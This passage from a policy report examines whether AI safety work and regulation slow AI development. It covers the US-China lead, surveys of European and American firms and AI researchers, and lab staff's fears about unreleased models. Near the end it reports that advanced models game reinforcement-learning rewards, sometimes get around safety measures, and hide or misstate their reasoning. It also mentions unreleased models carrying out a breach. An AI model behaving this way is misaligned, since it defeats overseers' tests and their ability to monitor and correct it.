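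Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use but does not train the leading models that the proposals mainly cover. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for those chips, while Amodei's thresholds would not. Huang and Amodei also disagree about selling chips to China, so Nvidia would lose business under another part of Amodei's plan however the government paced American companies.

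### Would China catch up?

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei takes this seriously. He wants to slow American development only as much as the country can without losing its lead, and to protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills for this purpose. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and it credits export controls with protecting that lead.

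Companies can gain no more time this way than the length of their lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months' worth of progress and so gain nine months for safety work. Slowing down more gently would spread the delay over a longer period without adding to it. The United States can delay longer without falling behind only if China slows down too.

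China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by stealing algorithms or the models themselves. When American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. If this reduced Chinese progress by a quarter in the example, China would need 36 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 18 months instead of nine. Nobody knows how large the effect is, and it would shrink as Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

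Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that losing the lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities the lead consists of, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would give a country military dominance over rivals with strong manufacturing, energy supplies and engineers. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these advantages, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His argument is strong against the view that every month of the lead is decisive, but weaker against the fear that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one.

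An agreement with China would remove much of the dilemma. Some experts told Nolan it could resemble nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspections. Ball thinks the United States and China could start without other countries, since the others would probably follow. The two governments would face the same temptation to cheat as two companies, but no court could fine them, so they would depend even more on verification.

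China's known response is limited. Around a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauds it for this in his November essay. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives their officials a reason to keep talking, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

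## What founders and managers report

A joint slowdown would bind only a few companies, but thousands of others build or buy AI. Several organisations have asked founders and managers at these firms whether rules hold them back. In one European survey, most small AI developers said regulation had delayed their products, but few called the delay significant. Most firms in the same survey expected additional rules to strengthen innovation.

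Nearly all of these surveys cover digital rules in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI safety debate.

### Small technology firms in Europe and America

ACT, the app developers' association, published the most detailed comparison in October 2025. It had hired the polling firm TechnoMetrica to survey owners and senior managers of technology companies with up to 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue. *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* covers 557 European firms, and *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* covers 516 American ones. TechnoMetrica recruited all the respondents through online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys.

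Nearly all of the gap in launch delays between European developers (58%) and American ones (44%) comes from the milder kind of delay.

| | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Developers whom regulation delayed "significantly" | 14% | 12% |
| Developers whom regulation delayed "somewhat" | 45% | 32% |
| AI users who say rules block or significantly hinder adoption | 17% | 23% |
| AI users who say rules have a moderate effect on adoption | 35% | 25% |
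| Firms whose top concern about AI is government regulation | 9% | 9% |
| Firms that expect regulation to speed up adoption | 61% | 54% |
| Firms that expect regulation to slow adoption | 16% | 19% |

About half the firms in each survey develop AI, so the figures for delay come from roughly 285 developers per survey. If these were random samples, the 14-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points and would be unlikely to result from chance alone. But that margin does not account for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

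American firms face fewer rules than European ones, but they were more likely to say that rules seriously hindered their use of AI, possibly because people judge a burden against what they are used to. An American manager may call "significant" what a German manager considers normal. If so, the surveys may understate the real difference in burden between the two regions.

Six in ten EU and UK firms also reported delayed access to AI, with 46% calling the delay minor and 14% significant. ACT's summary describes this as delayed access to "frontier AI models", but the detailed results refer to "AI tools", a much broader category. The only European firm the summary quotes on the subject complains about Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, which are features of Apple's devices. In the European survey, 85% of AI users used ChatGPT, compared with 86% in the American one. GovAI found that companies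 did not delay any publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, although that was after the survey.

Thirty-five percent of European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. The most common changes involved data handling (63%) and safety checks (61%). This is one of the few places where the survey touches on safety, but it is unclear whether the safety checks were reduced or expanded. A third of these developers had added or expanded disclaimers, so some of the changes to safety checks may also have been additions.

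In its summary of the results, ACT calls regulation a speed bump in the United States and a brake in Europe. Its president, Morgan Reed, introduced the results by saying that "we've long known" European rules were harming innovation. He also told Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, that he hoped Europe would pause. ACT may still have run a fair survey, but because it already held this view, it has a reason to publicise the results selectively.

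ACT's press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, reports that 76% of firms feel at least a moderate effect on adoption. The detailed results give 52%, and the 76% figure is correct only if it includes the 24% who reported a slight effect. Neither the release nor the summary mentions that 59% of the European firms thought additional regulation would strengthen innovation and 15% thought it would weaken it.

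Those favourable answers also deserve some scepticism. The answer about faster adoption apparently included a reason, "by creating more clarity and trust", which makes it easier to choose. Respondents were also judging unspecified future rules, so each could imagine good ones. A developer can believe both that present rules delay launches and that clearer rules would help.

ACT also groups the EU and the UK together in its comparison, although 22% of the European firms were British. The EU's AI Act applies to British firms only if they sell into the EU. The British laws that ACT blames govern data protection and digital competition.

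### Reworking the estimated loss

ACT estimates that delays cost the average small technology firm in the EU and UK between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. The formula in a footnote to its summary omits a crucial number.

Most of the estimate consists of savings that firms lose because they get AI models late. ACT starts with a typical firm's operating costs of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four fractions:

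- 0.85, the share of firms that save money by using AI;
- 0.60, the share that face delays;
- 0.50, the assumed share of savings that depend on the delayed models;
- 0.70, the share of the loss that remains after firms find workarounds.

The product of the fractions is 0.1785, so the calculation for a 12-month delay is:

$1,750,000 × 0.1785 = $312,375

ACT reports this as $313,000, probably because it rounded the operating costs. For a three-month delay, ACT uses a quarter of that amount, or $78,000.

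The formula never asks how much money AI saves. The figure of 85% is the share of firms that save anything at all. Leaving out the size of the saving amounts to assuming that AI would eliminate those firms' entire operating costs. According to ACT's own survey, the median saving was 8.9%. Including it gives:

$312,375 × 0.089 = $27,801

The lost savings therefore come to about $28,000 for a 12-month delay and $7,000 for a three-month delay, less than a tenth of the published figures.

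The American survey provides a rough check. American firms that saved money with AI reported a median saving of 10.7%, which is 1.8 percentage points more than European firms. If late access to models caused the whole difference, it would cost a European firm with operating costs of $1.75 million about $31,500 a year. That is close to the corrected figure and about a tenth of $313,000.

The rest of ACT's estimate is lost revenue. ACT multiplies the median firm's revenue of $2.15 million by 29%, the share of firms that lost clients or revenue opportunities, and assumes that each of these firms lost 5% to 10% of its revenue. This gives an average loss of $31,000 to $62,000 per firm. But the 29% appears to refer only to firms that had experienced delays, which were 60% of the total. If so, only about 17% of all firms lost clients or revenue opportunities, and the average loss falls to $19,000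 to $37,000.

| | ACT's estimate | Including the size of the saving | Also correcting the share that lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost savings | $78,000–313,000 | $7,000–28,000 | $7,000–28,000 |
| Lost revenue | $31,000–62,000 | $31,000–62,000 | $19,000–37,000 |
| Total per firm per year | $109,000–375,000 | $38,000–90,000 | $26,000–65,000 |

The corrected total is 1.2% to 3% of the median firm's revenue, compared with 5% to 17% in the original. Even the corrected range may be too high. Its upper end assumes that every delay lasts a year, although most of the affected firms called their delays minor. Nobody measured the 5% to 10% loss of revenue, either. Still, $65,000 could pay much of an engineer's salary, which matters to a small firm.

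Firms also expect fairly modest compliance costs. In the European survey, 59% expected to spend less than $25,000 or 200 staff hours a year complying with AI rules, and 5% expected to spend more than $100,000 or 500 hours. These costs would be in addition to any losses from delays.

### "Regulatory friction" among European founders

DutchBasecamp's survey of 155 founders, published in July 2026, had more negative results. According to CCIA, 79% said overlapping rules had a major impact on their business in the past year. 45% paused or cancelled features, 58% delayed entering another EU country, and 44% lost deals or closed them late. Nearly a quarter spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance.

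The word "major" may be too strong. CCIA also reports that 21% of respondents felt no material impact, so the other 79% probably includes everyone who reported any material impact, major or not.

DutchBasecamp's budget figure is much higher than ACT's results would suggest. For ACT's typical firm, even $100,000 would be less than 6% of operating costs. DutchBasecamp's founders may have counted more kinds of work as compliance, and its interviews included companies in finance and digital health, which must follow many rules unrelated to AI.

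The respondents may also have been unusually frustrated. DutchBasecamp invited people to take part through The Next Web's *EU-Nough tech rules?*, an article promoting the launch event. The article opens with founders' warnings that overlapping regulation is slowing innovation, then describes blocked products and rising costs before asking readers to contribute. Founders with no complaints had little reason to respond, and everyone who responded had just read other people's complaints.

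This kind of selection can have a large effect. If only half of all founders had suffered from regulation, but those who had were four times as likely to take part as those who hadn't, 80% of respondents would report suffering from it. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and recruitment through DutchBasecamp's own network may have been more balanced. But because selection can distort results this much, CCIA was right to warn against generalising from them.

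CCIA itself used the results less cautiously, calling them a wake-up call for EU negotiators. Unlock Innovation's *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event* (2026) describes the launch as part of CCIA's campaign to simplify EU technology rules.

Asking people about their plans can also exaggerate the effect of rules. In DutchBasecamp's survey, 24% were considering moving their headquarters or had already done so, mainly because of regulation. The European Commission's research centre put the relocation rate for start-ups with venture capital at between 3.3% and 4.3%, according to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*. The European Investment Bank found a rate of about one in ten among companies already growing fast. These figures cover moves for any reason, so the share that moved because of regulation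 is even lower. Considering a move does some harm, since a founder who may move could put off hiring, but it is much less serious than leaving.

ITPro reports that founders attributed much of the cost to not knowing what compliance would require, and that they often mentioned duties under the AI Act that did not yet apply to them. This supports the argument that uncertainty can slow a firm even before a rule applies, though DutchBasecamp did not estimate how much of the cost came from the AI Act.

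### What start-ups predicted in 2022

An older survey, *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022), asked 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms about a draft of the AI Act, so its forecasts can be compared with what happened. Liebl and Klein worked at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. National AI associations and start-up incubators also took part.

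About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. Burges Salmon reported that 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. That figure comes from the survey's summary, but the detailed results put the share at about 12%. The figures may differ because respondents could choose several answers, making one a share of firms and the other a share of answers. Among the investors, 73%, or only about 11 people, thought the Act would make European AI start-ups less competitive.

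The questionnaire's wording favoured negative answers. The option labelled "Neutral impact" said that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits, which is a negative answer. Start-ups that expected costs and benefits to balance had no accurate option. Before asking respondents to estimate compliance costs, Liebl and Klein also told them that the EU's estimates ranged from about €160,000 to €330,000 for a firm with 50 employees and one high-risk product. Half of those who answered gave a figure within that range. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just read, so these answers only weakly support the EU's estimates.

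Later data show little sign of the investors' gloomier predictions. European AI companies raised a record $21.8 billion in 2025, 58% more than the year before, according to Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reports the venture capital firm Atomico's figure for start-ups of all kinds. The European Investment Fund, or EIF (2026), surveyed 538 fund managers and found that more than 70% were investing in AI. Only 1% expected to reduce their AI investments over the next two to three years.

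However, this doesn't show the Act was harmless. The start-ups answered in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared and investors around the world rushed into AI. European funding might have grown even faster without the Act. The totals also don't separate high-risk products from others, so they don't show whether investors avoided high-risk start-ups, as predicted. The EU has since changed the draft, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

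One start-up in Liebl and Klein's study shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a single law. It had trained a model to predict how much donated blood hospitals would need, which could have reduced waste. The project ended because the hospitals' data protection officers could not give it access to the data it needed. Its system for predicting dangerous pressure in the brain needed a medical device certificate, which would cost €300,000 to €400,000 and involve a wait of about a year. The company was considering leaving medical AI for music, and said that the AI Act made its costs harder to predict. If it had left, a survey might have attributed its exit to the AI Act, although older laws had caused most of its problems.

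### How regulation compares with other obstacles

Surveys that ask only about regulation cannot show whether it matters more than money, skills or customers. EIF asked its fund managers to compare conditions for AI development in the EU and the United States. They rated regulation poorly, but rated three other conditions even lower.

| Condition for AI development | Worse in the EU than in the US | Better in the EU |
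|---|---|---|
| Access to capital | 87% | 3% |
| Opportunities to sell or list a company | 84% | 3% |
| Conditions for growing a company | 83% | 4% |
| Regulation | 76% | 10% |
| Computing power and infrastructure | 70% | 5% |
| Talent | 48% | 18% |

The ranking depends partly on how the answers are counted. If only "much worse" answers count, regulation comes second at 41%, behind access to capital at 45%. The obstacles also affect one another. For example, different national rules make it harder for a company to grow across Europe, which makes the company less attractive to investors. Fund managers know a lot about capital and selling companies, so they may give those more weight than an engineer would.

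Founders also dislike the rules, but they have other complaints. In a survey for Atomico's 2025 report on European technology, almost 70% of founders called Europe's regulatory environment too restrictive, and 18% called it supportive. Capital Riesgo lists market fragmentation, capital markets and labour regulations as the top barriers. Brewer (2025), in *VivaTech Digest*, notes that Atomico's partners on the report included Amazon Web Services and HSBC's innovation bank. These sponsors would benefit from a growing technology industry, but they have less at stake in any one AI rule than the backers of a lobbying campaign do.

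Opinion was still divided in October 2026. Dembinski (2026), in *'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out*, reports that one in three founders were considering leaving, while half of investors thought Europe had become more attractive. Perhaps raising money was getting easier but running a company day to day was not.

Official statistics cover a wider range of businesses, most of which buy AI rather than build it. According to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. The AI Act became law during this period, so it did not stop adoption, though adoption might have been faster without it.

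Eurostat's figures for legal worries look large or small depending on which businesses are counted. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI) reports the results for the 11.1% of EU businesses that had considered AI but were not using it. Of these, 70% lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% feared breaking data protection rules. Those unsure of the legal consequences therefore make up about 6% of all businesses (54% of 11.1%). An analysis reported by Euronews (2026) puts the share of European businesses that cited legal uncertainty slightly higher, at 7.5%, probably because it combined the national figures differently.

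More than half of the businesses that had considered AI without adopting it were concerned about legal uncertainty, so clearer law might persuade some of them to adopt it. But most businesses without AI had never considered it, and changing the law would probably have little effect on them by itself.

In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses in 12 member countries. It found that the main obstacles to using digital tools effectively were lack of time, maintenance costs and skill gaps. The sample was not representative, but the OECD has no obvious interest in blaming or defending AI rules.

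There is little academic evidence on the AI Act itself. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners in early 2026, mainly in Germany. The participants considered the Act highly relevant, but many of their organisations had no systematic way to turn its duties into requirements that engineers could test. This suggests that some firms had hardly begun work on compliance. Fifteen people are far too few to estimate how common that is, and the researchers were also exploring demand for an AI tool that would do some of the work.

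### Managers who say responsible AI speeds them up

Managers at larger companies gave a much more positive account in 2022. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked 22 academics and practitioners whether they agreed that responsible AI "constrains AI-related innovation". Nineteen disagreed, according to the Review's *RAI Enables the Kind of Innovation That Matters*. In a related survey of more than 1,000 executives, nearly 40% of managers at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue said their responsible AI work had already sped up innovation.

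The panel was not neutral. It included the chief ethical and humane use officer of the software company Salesforce and the head of responsible AI at the clothing company H&M. People in such jobs know what the work involves but would find it awkward to tell their employers that it slows their colleagues down. BCG advises companies on AI and could sell more of that advice if managers believed that responsible AI is profitable.

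Some panellists also disagreed with the statement by redefining innovation, so their disagreement is not evidence that responsible AI causes no delay. David Hardoon, the chief data and AI officer of a Philippine bank, said responsible AI constrained mathematical innovation "to some extent" and must constrain applications. He compared it to traffic rules that limit how fast people drive. Others counted only beneficial innovation, as Eguiluz and colleagues do.

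The managers' answers are closer to a report of experience, but fewer than half said that innovation had accelerated. The published results don't show how many of the rest saw no change and how many saw a slowdown. Among organisations with mature responsible AI programmes, 64% reported faster innovation. Such programmes may help companies innovate, or successful and well-managed companies may be able to afford better programmes. Managers at a company that has spent heavily on a programme also have a reason to see benefits.

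These results don't contradict the complaints from small European firms. Responsible AI is mostly voluntary, so a company can drop a procedure that wastes time and keep one that finds faults early, whereas founders have to meet legal duties whether or not they are useful. In addition, the managers work for larger companies, which can bear fixed costs more easily.

Legal uncertainty troubled large companies too, according to a later survey of 2,300 senior leaders and decision-makers by the IT company NTT Data. CIO Dive reports that more than four in five considered regulation of generative AI unclear and said this held back further investment. If one question combined those two points, a manager who found the rules unclear but invested anyway could not have answered it accurately. About a third of the leaders put innovation ahead of responsibility, another third did the reverse, and the rest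 valued them equally.

### Blame and missing questions

Even honest respondents can misjudge what delayed them. Suppose a product needs a six-week legal review and eight weeks of engineering, and both begin on the same day. After five weeks, the founder could truthfully say that the lawyers had not finished. But the review caused no delay, because the engineering would have taken eight weeks anyway. If the engineering had taken four weeks, the same review would have delayed the launch by two weeks.

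Founders and managers can also give misleading answers without lying. Founders may blame regulation for a delayed launch because that is easier to tell investors than that the product did not work. Managers in charge of safety may understate the slowdown because they can easily remember a fault that a test caught, but may never hear about a product that a colleague dropped to avoid the test.

In a better survey, researchers would choose firms at random from a business register and ask each about its most recent launch, whether or not it was late. They would ask how many days each cause of delay added and which causes, if removed, would have let the firm launch sooner. The answers would still depend on memory, but the researchers could check some of them against product plans and release dates.

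Such a survey would also have to specify which rules it covers. The Next Web's article about the DutchBasecamp study lists six sets of EU law, and only one is the AI Act. The others govern personal data, cybersecurity, medical devices and the digital resilience of financial firms. When ACT asked European developers what had delayed them, 21% named compliance and approval processes, 18% data privacy and security, and 16% regulatory uncertainty. The closest category to AI safety was algorithm transparency and ethics, at 12%.

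## What AI researchers and laboratory staff report

Researchers and engineers do the work that safety tests and rules might slow. In surveys, few call safety work a waste of time. They were split in 2023 and 2024 over whether AI should advance more slowly. By November 2026, some staff at the leading laboratories feared that their newest models were too dangerous to release.

Researchers say three things about safety and speed that are easily confused. Suppose a researcher needs ten weeks to build a model, and a safety test adds two more. She can truthfully say that safety work slows her down. If her manager cuts the test to one week to meet a launch date, she can also say that the rush to launch is limiting safety work. She may also believe that the whole field should go slower, but that is an opinion about what should happen, not a report of a delay. Shortening the test also shortens the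 delay it causes, so complaints about rushed safety work suggest that safety is slowing companies less than it could.

### Does safety work slow researchers down?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% agreed. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

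The statement combines two claims, that safety work slows progress and that it wastes time. Someone who thinks safety tests take months but are worth it would therefore disagree with the statement. Field summarises the result as strong disagreement that safety work slows progress, but it is better evidence that few experts resent the work. Many respondents also knew little about safety work. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People in industry disagreed with the statement more strongly than academics did, but at most 18 respondents worked in industry.

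*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that safety tools often duplicate one another or do not work together, which adds development time and cost. The paper is the proceedings of a November 2024 meeting at which Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some safeguards, so the problem falls mainly on developers who build products on open models, which anyone can download. The proceedings give no estimate of how much time these developers lose. Because the cause is a lack of common standards, this evidence supports the argument that shared standards can save time.

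The same developers complain that new uses of AI appear faster than safeguards for them. For example, doctors have adopted tools that transcribe their conversations with patients, and researchers have found treatments in the resulting records that the tools made up. Safety work can therefore slow developers down even when they aren't doing enough of it.

Some laboratory staff already supported extensive safety checks in 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey of 51 experts from that spring. Almost all agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. On a scale from −2 to 2, laboratory staff gave 50 proposed practices an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 among people in civil society and 1.16 among academics.

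That gap is less certain than the published statistical test suggests, because the test treated every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 50. Schuett and colleagues also chose people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so the laboratory respondents were probably not the engineers whom the checks would delay. Even in this sympathetic group, 16% disagreed that laboratories should avoid sudden jumps in capability. No other practice drew as much disagreement, and few others come as close to limiting the pace of progress.

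### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, run by a team at University College London, which asked researchers an open question about their worries. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and obtained 4,260 usable responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the share of invitees who started the questionnaire, but only 4.3% gave usable responses.

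About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government, so the survey is weak evidence about staff at AI companies. Its data is also older than its publication date suggests. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, the first report on the survey, appeared in March 2025. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), respondents completed the survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

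Most of the researchers (54%) thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into categories, some of which appear below.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
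| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Regulation | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing or stalling | 1.0% |

The regulation category covers complaints about too little regulation as well as too much, so at most about 150 researchers were mainly worried that governments would overregulate AI. The last category is even weaker evidence of that worry, because the published example is from someone who thought development might stall after some years, which could happen for purely technical reasons.

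The other researchers may still have experienced delays. A researcher could lose a month each year to paperwork but worry more about criminals using AI.

For the same reason, the figure for existential risk does not show that 97% of researchers dismiss the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks. But it depends on how they grouped the answers. Including answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment could raise it to 12%, though the total would be lower if some answers fall into more than one category.

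In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This finding and the previous one seem very different, but they are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity in the distant future and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

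Both teams' views could affect how they frame the subject. O'Donovan's team thinks that the public debate exaggerates extreme risks, and it describes AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

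### Should the field go slower?

Grace and colleagues asked about pace most directly, with a question on what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The UCL team asked for reactions to the statement that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asked 1,013 experts in the United States whether they worried more that the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

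| Survey | Fieldwork | Slower progress or more regulation | Faster progress or less regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 35% preferred slower progress | 39% preferred faster progress |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | About 40% disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible | 29% agreed |
| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | 56% worried more that regulation would not go far enough | At most 23% worried more that it would go too far |

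AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", which removes the fear that a rival will get ahead. Even so, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower progress, and only 5% wanted "much slower" progress.

Another 27% preferred the current speed, which at the time was that of 2023. Altogether, 62% preferred that pace or a slower one. If Dario Amodei is right that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, some of these people might now want a slowdown even if their preferred pace hasn't changed.

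Researchers can also want more safety work without wanting slower progress. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of those asked thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues assigned many of their questions to random groups of respondents. If the groups asked about safety research and about the pace of AI were alike, at least half of the people who wanted more safety research did not want AI to slow down.

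The UCL result sounds more cautious, but the statement was so extreme that even a researcher who wanted companies to go almost as fast as possible, with a few more tests, would disagree with it. About three in ten respondents took neither side. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which resembles the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding.

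The experts Pew surveyed supported regulation, though 47% were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. Pew found them among authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some on policy and ethics, so not all of them build AI. One expert at a non-profit wanted regulation limited enough that "we can innovate and we can compete", but thought having no guardrails would be "wild".

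Opinion may have shifted since then. On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 35% support for slowing down, because Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress worldwide, and a researcher could want to restrain the most powerful models while medical AI speeds up. Still, a shift would be unsurprising after the Hugging Face breach and the July statement on pacing by laboratory staff.

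### Differences between universities and companies

Researchers who work in companies trust companies more than academics do. According to Pew's more detailed *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), 39% of experts in private business had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at colleges and universities. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

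Many company researchers nevertheless accept some restrictions that would be costly for their employers. In the same survey, 43% of them thought AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. Such a rule concerns copyright more than safety, but it could slow the training of large models more than most safety rules would.

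Frontier laboratories seem to take the most dramatic risks more seriously than universities do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left them. The laboratory researchers all said they regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves, and their employers encouraged this. Academics were more sceptical. One doctoral student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

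Laboratory researchers attributed this difference to having seen sceptical predictions fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a laboratory, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their technology will do. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. The team found some of the 182 people it invited through personal contacts, so its counts do not represent the field.

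Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. One frontier researcher thought that a fixed limit might ban progress that turned out to be harmless. Another expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Several preferred requiring companies to report what they were doing, which would probably slow the companies much less than fixed limits would.

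### Safety work under commercial pressure

Ten of the 25 interviews included the argument that laboratories need revenue and investment, so they cannot afford to keep their best models to themselves. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a start-up founder, who pointed out that laboratories must keep raising billions of dollars. One professor predicted that once AI systems could run whole research projects, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Neither worked at a frontier laboratory, so both were describing the incentives from outside.

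Only three interviewees raised a conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a specific risk of automated AI research. The interviewers asked about future AI systems, not recent launches, so the low count does not show that such conflicts are rare. A much more common fear, raised in 17 interviews, was that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

By September 2026, this worry was about the present as well as the future. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting Amodei's essay, posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The lead, whose job is safety work, was clearly saying that speed is putting pressure on that work, not that safety work is slowing Anthropic down.

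François and colleagues write that, where regulation is missing or unsettled, concern for reputation is often a key reason companies adopt safety measures. An employee may therefore find it easier to argue for delaying a launch when a fault would embarrass the company than when nobody outside would notice it. Regulation could strengthen the employee's case, but only by delaying some launches.

### Fears about unreleased models

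On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources described two technical reasons for alarm. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and more capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. If so, a test could reveal much less even if it took as long as before.

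Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people, some of whom worked outside OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies together had roughly 15,000 employees, judging by Andrew Trask's estimates of staff shares for the July statement. Even if every source had worked there, they would have been about 0.2% of the staff, so the claim about "many employees" rests on what these people said about their colleagues. Anonymity lets staff criticise an employer without risking their jobs, but it also prevents readers from judging how much each person knew.

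Some of the report is easy to believe. The companies clearly had internal models of extraordinary ability, since an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face breach. The sources' fear that executives would put profit ahead of safety is harder to check. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us".

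If the companies withheld these models, users would get better AI later, but frontier development might not slow. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could still use the model to write code and design its successor, and would have more computing power for this work if it were not also serving customers.

Well before staff raised these fears, researchers had expected companies to keep their best models internal. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for themselves. Their detailed results are more mixed. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

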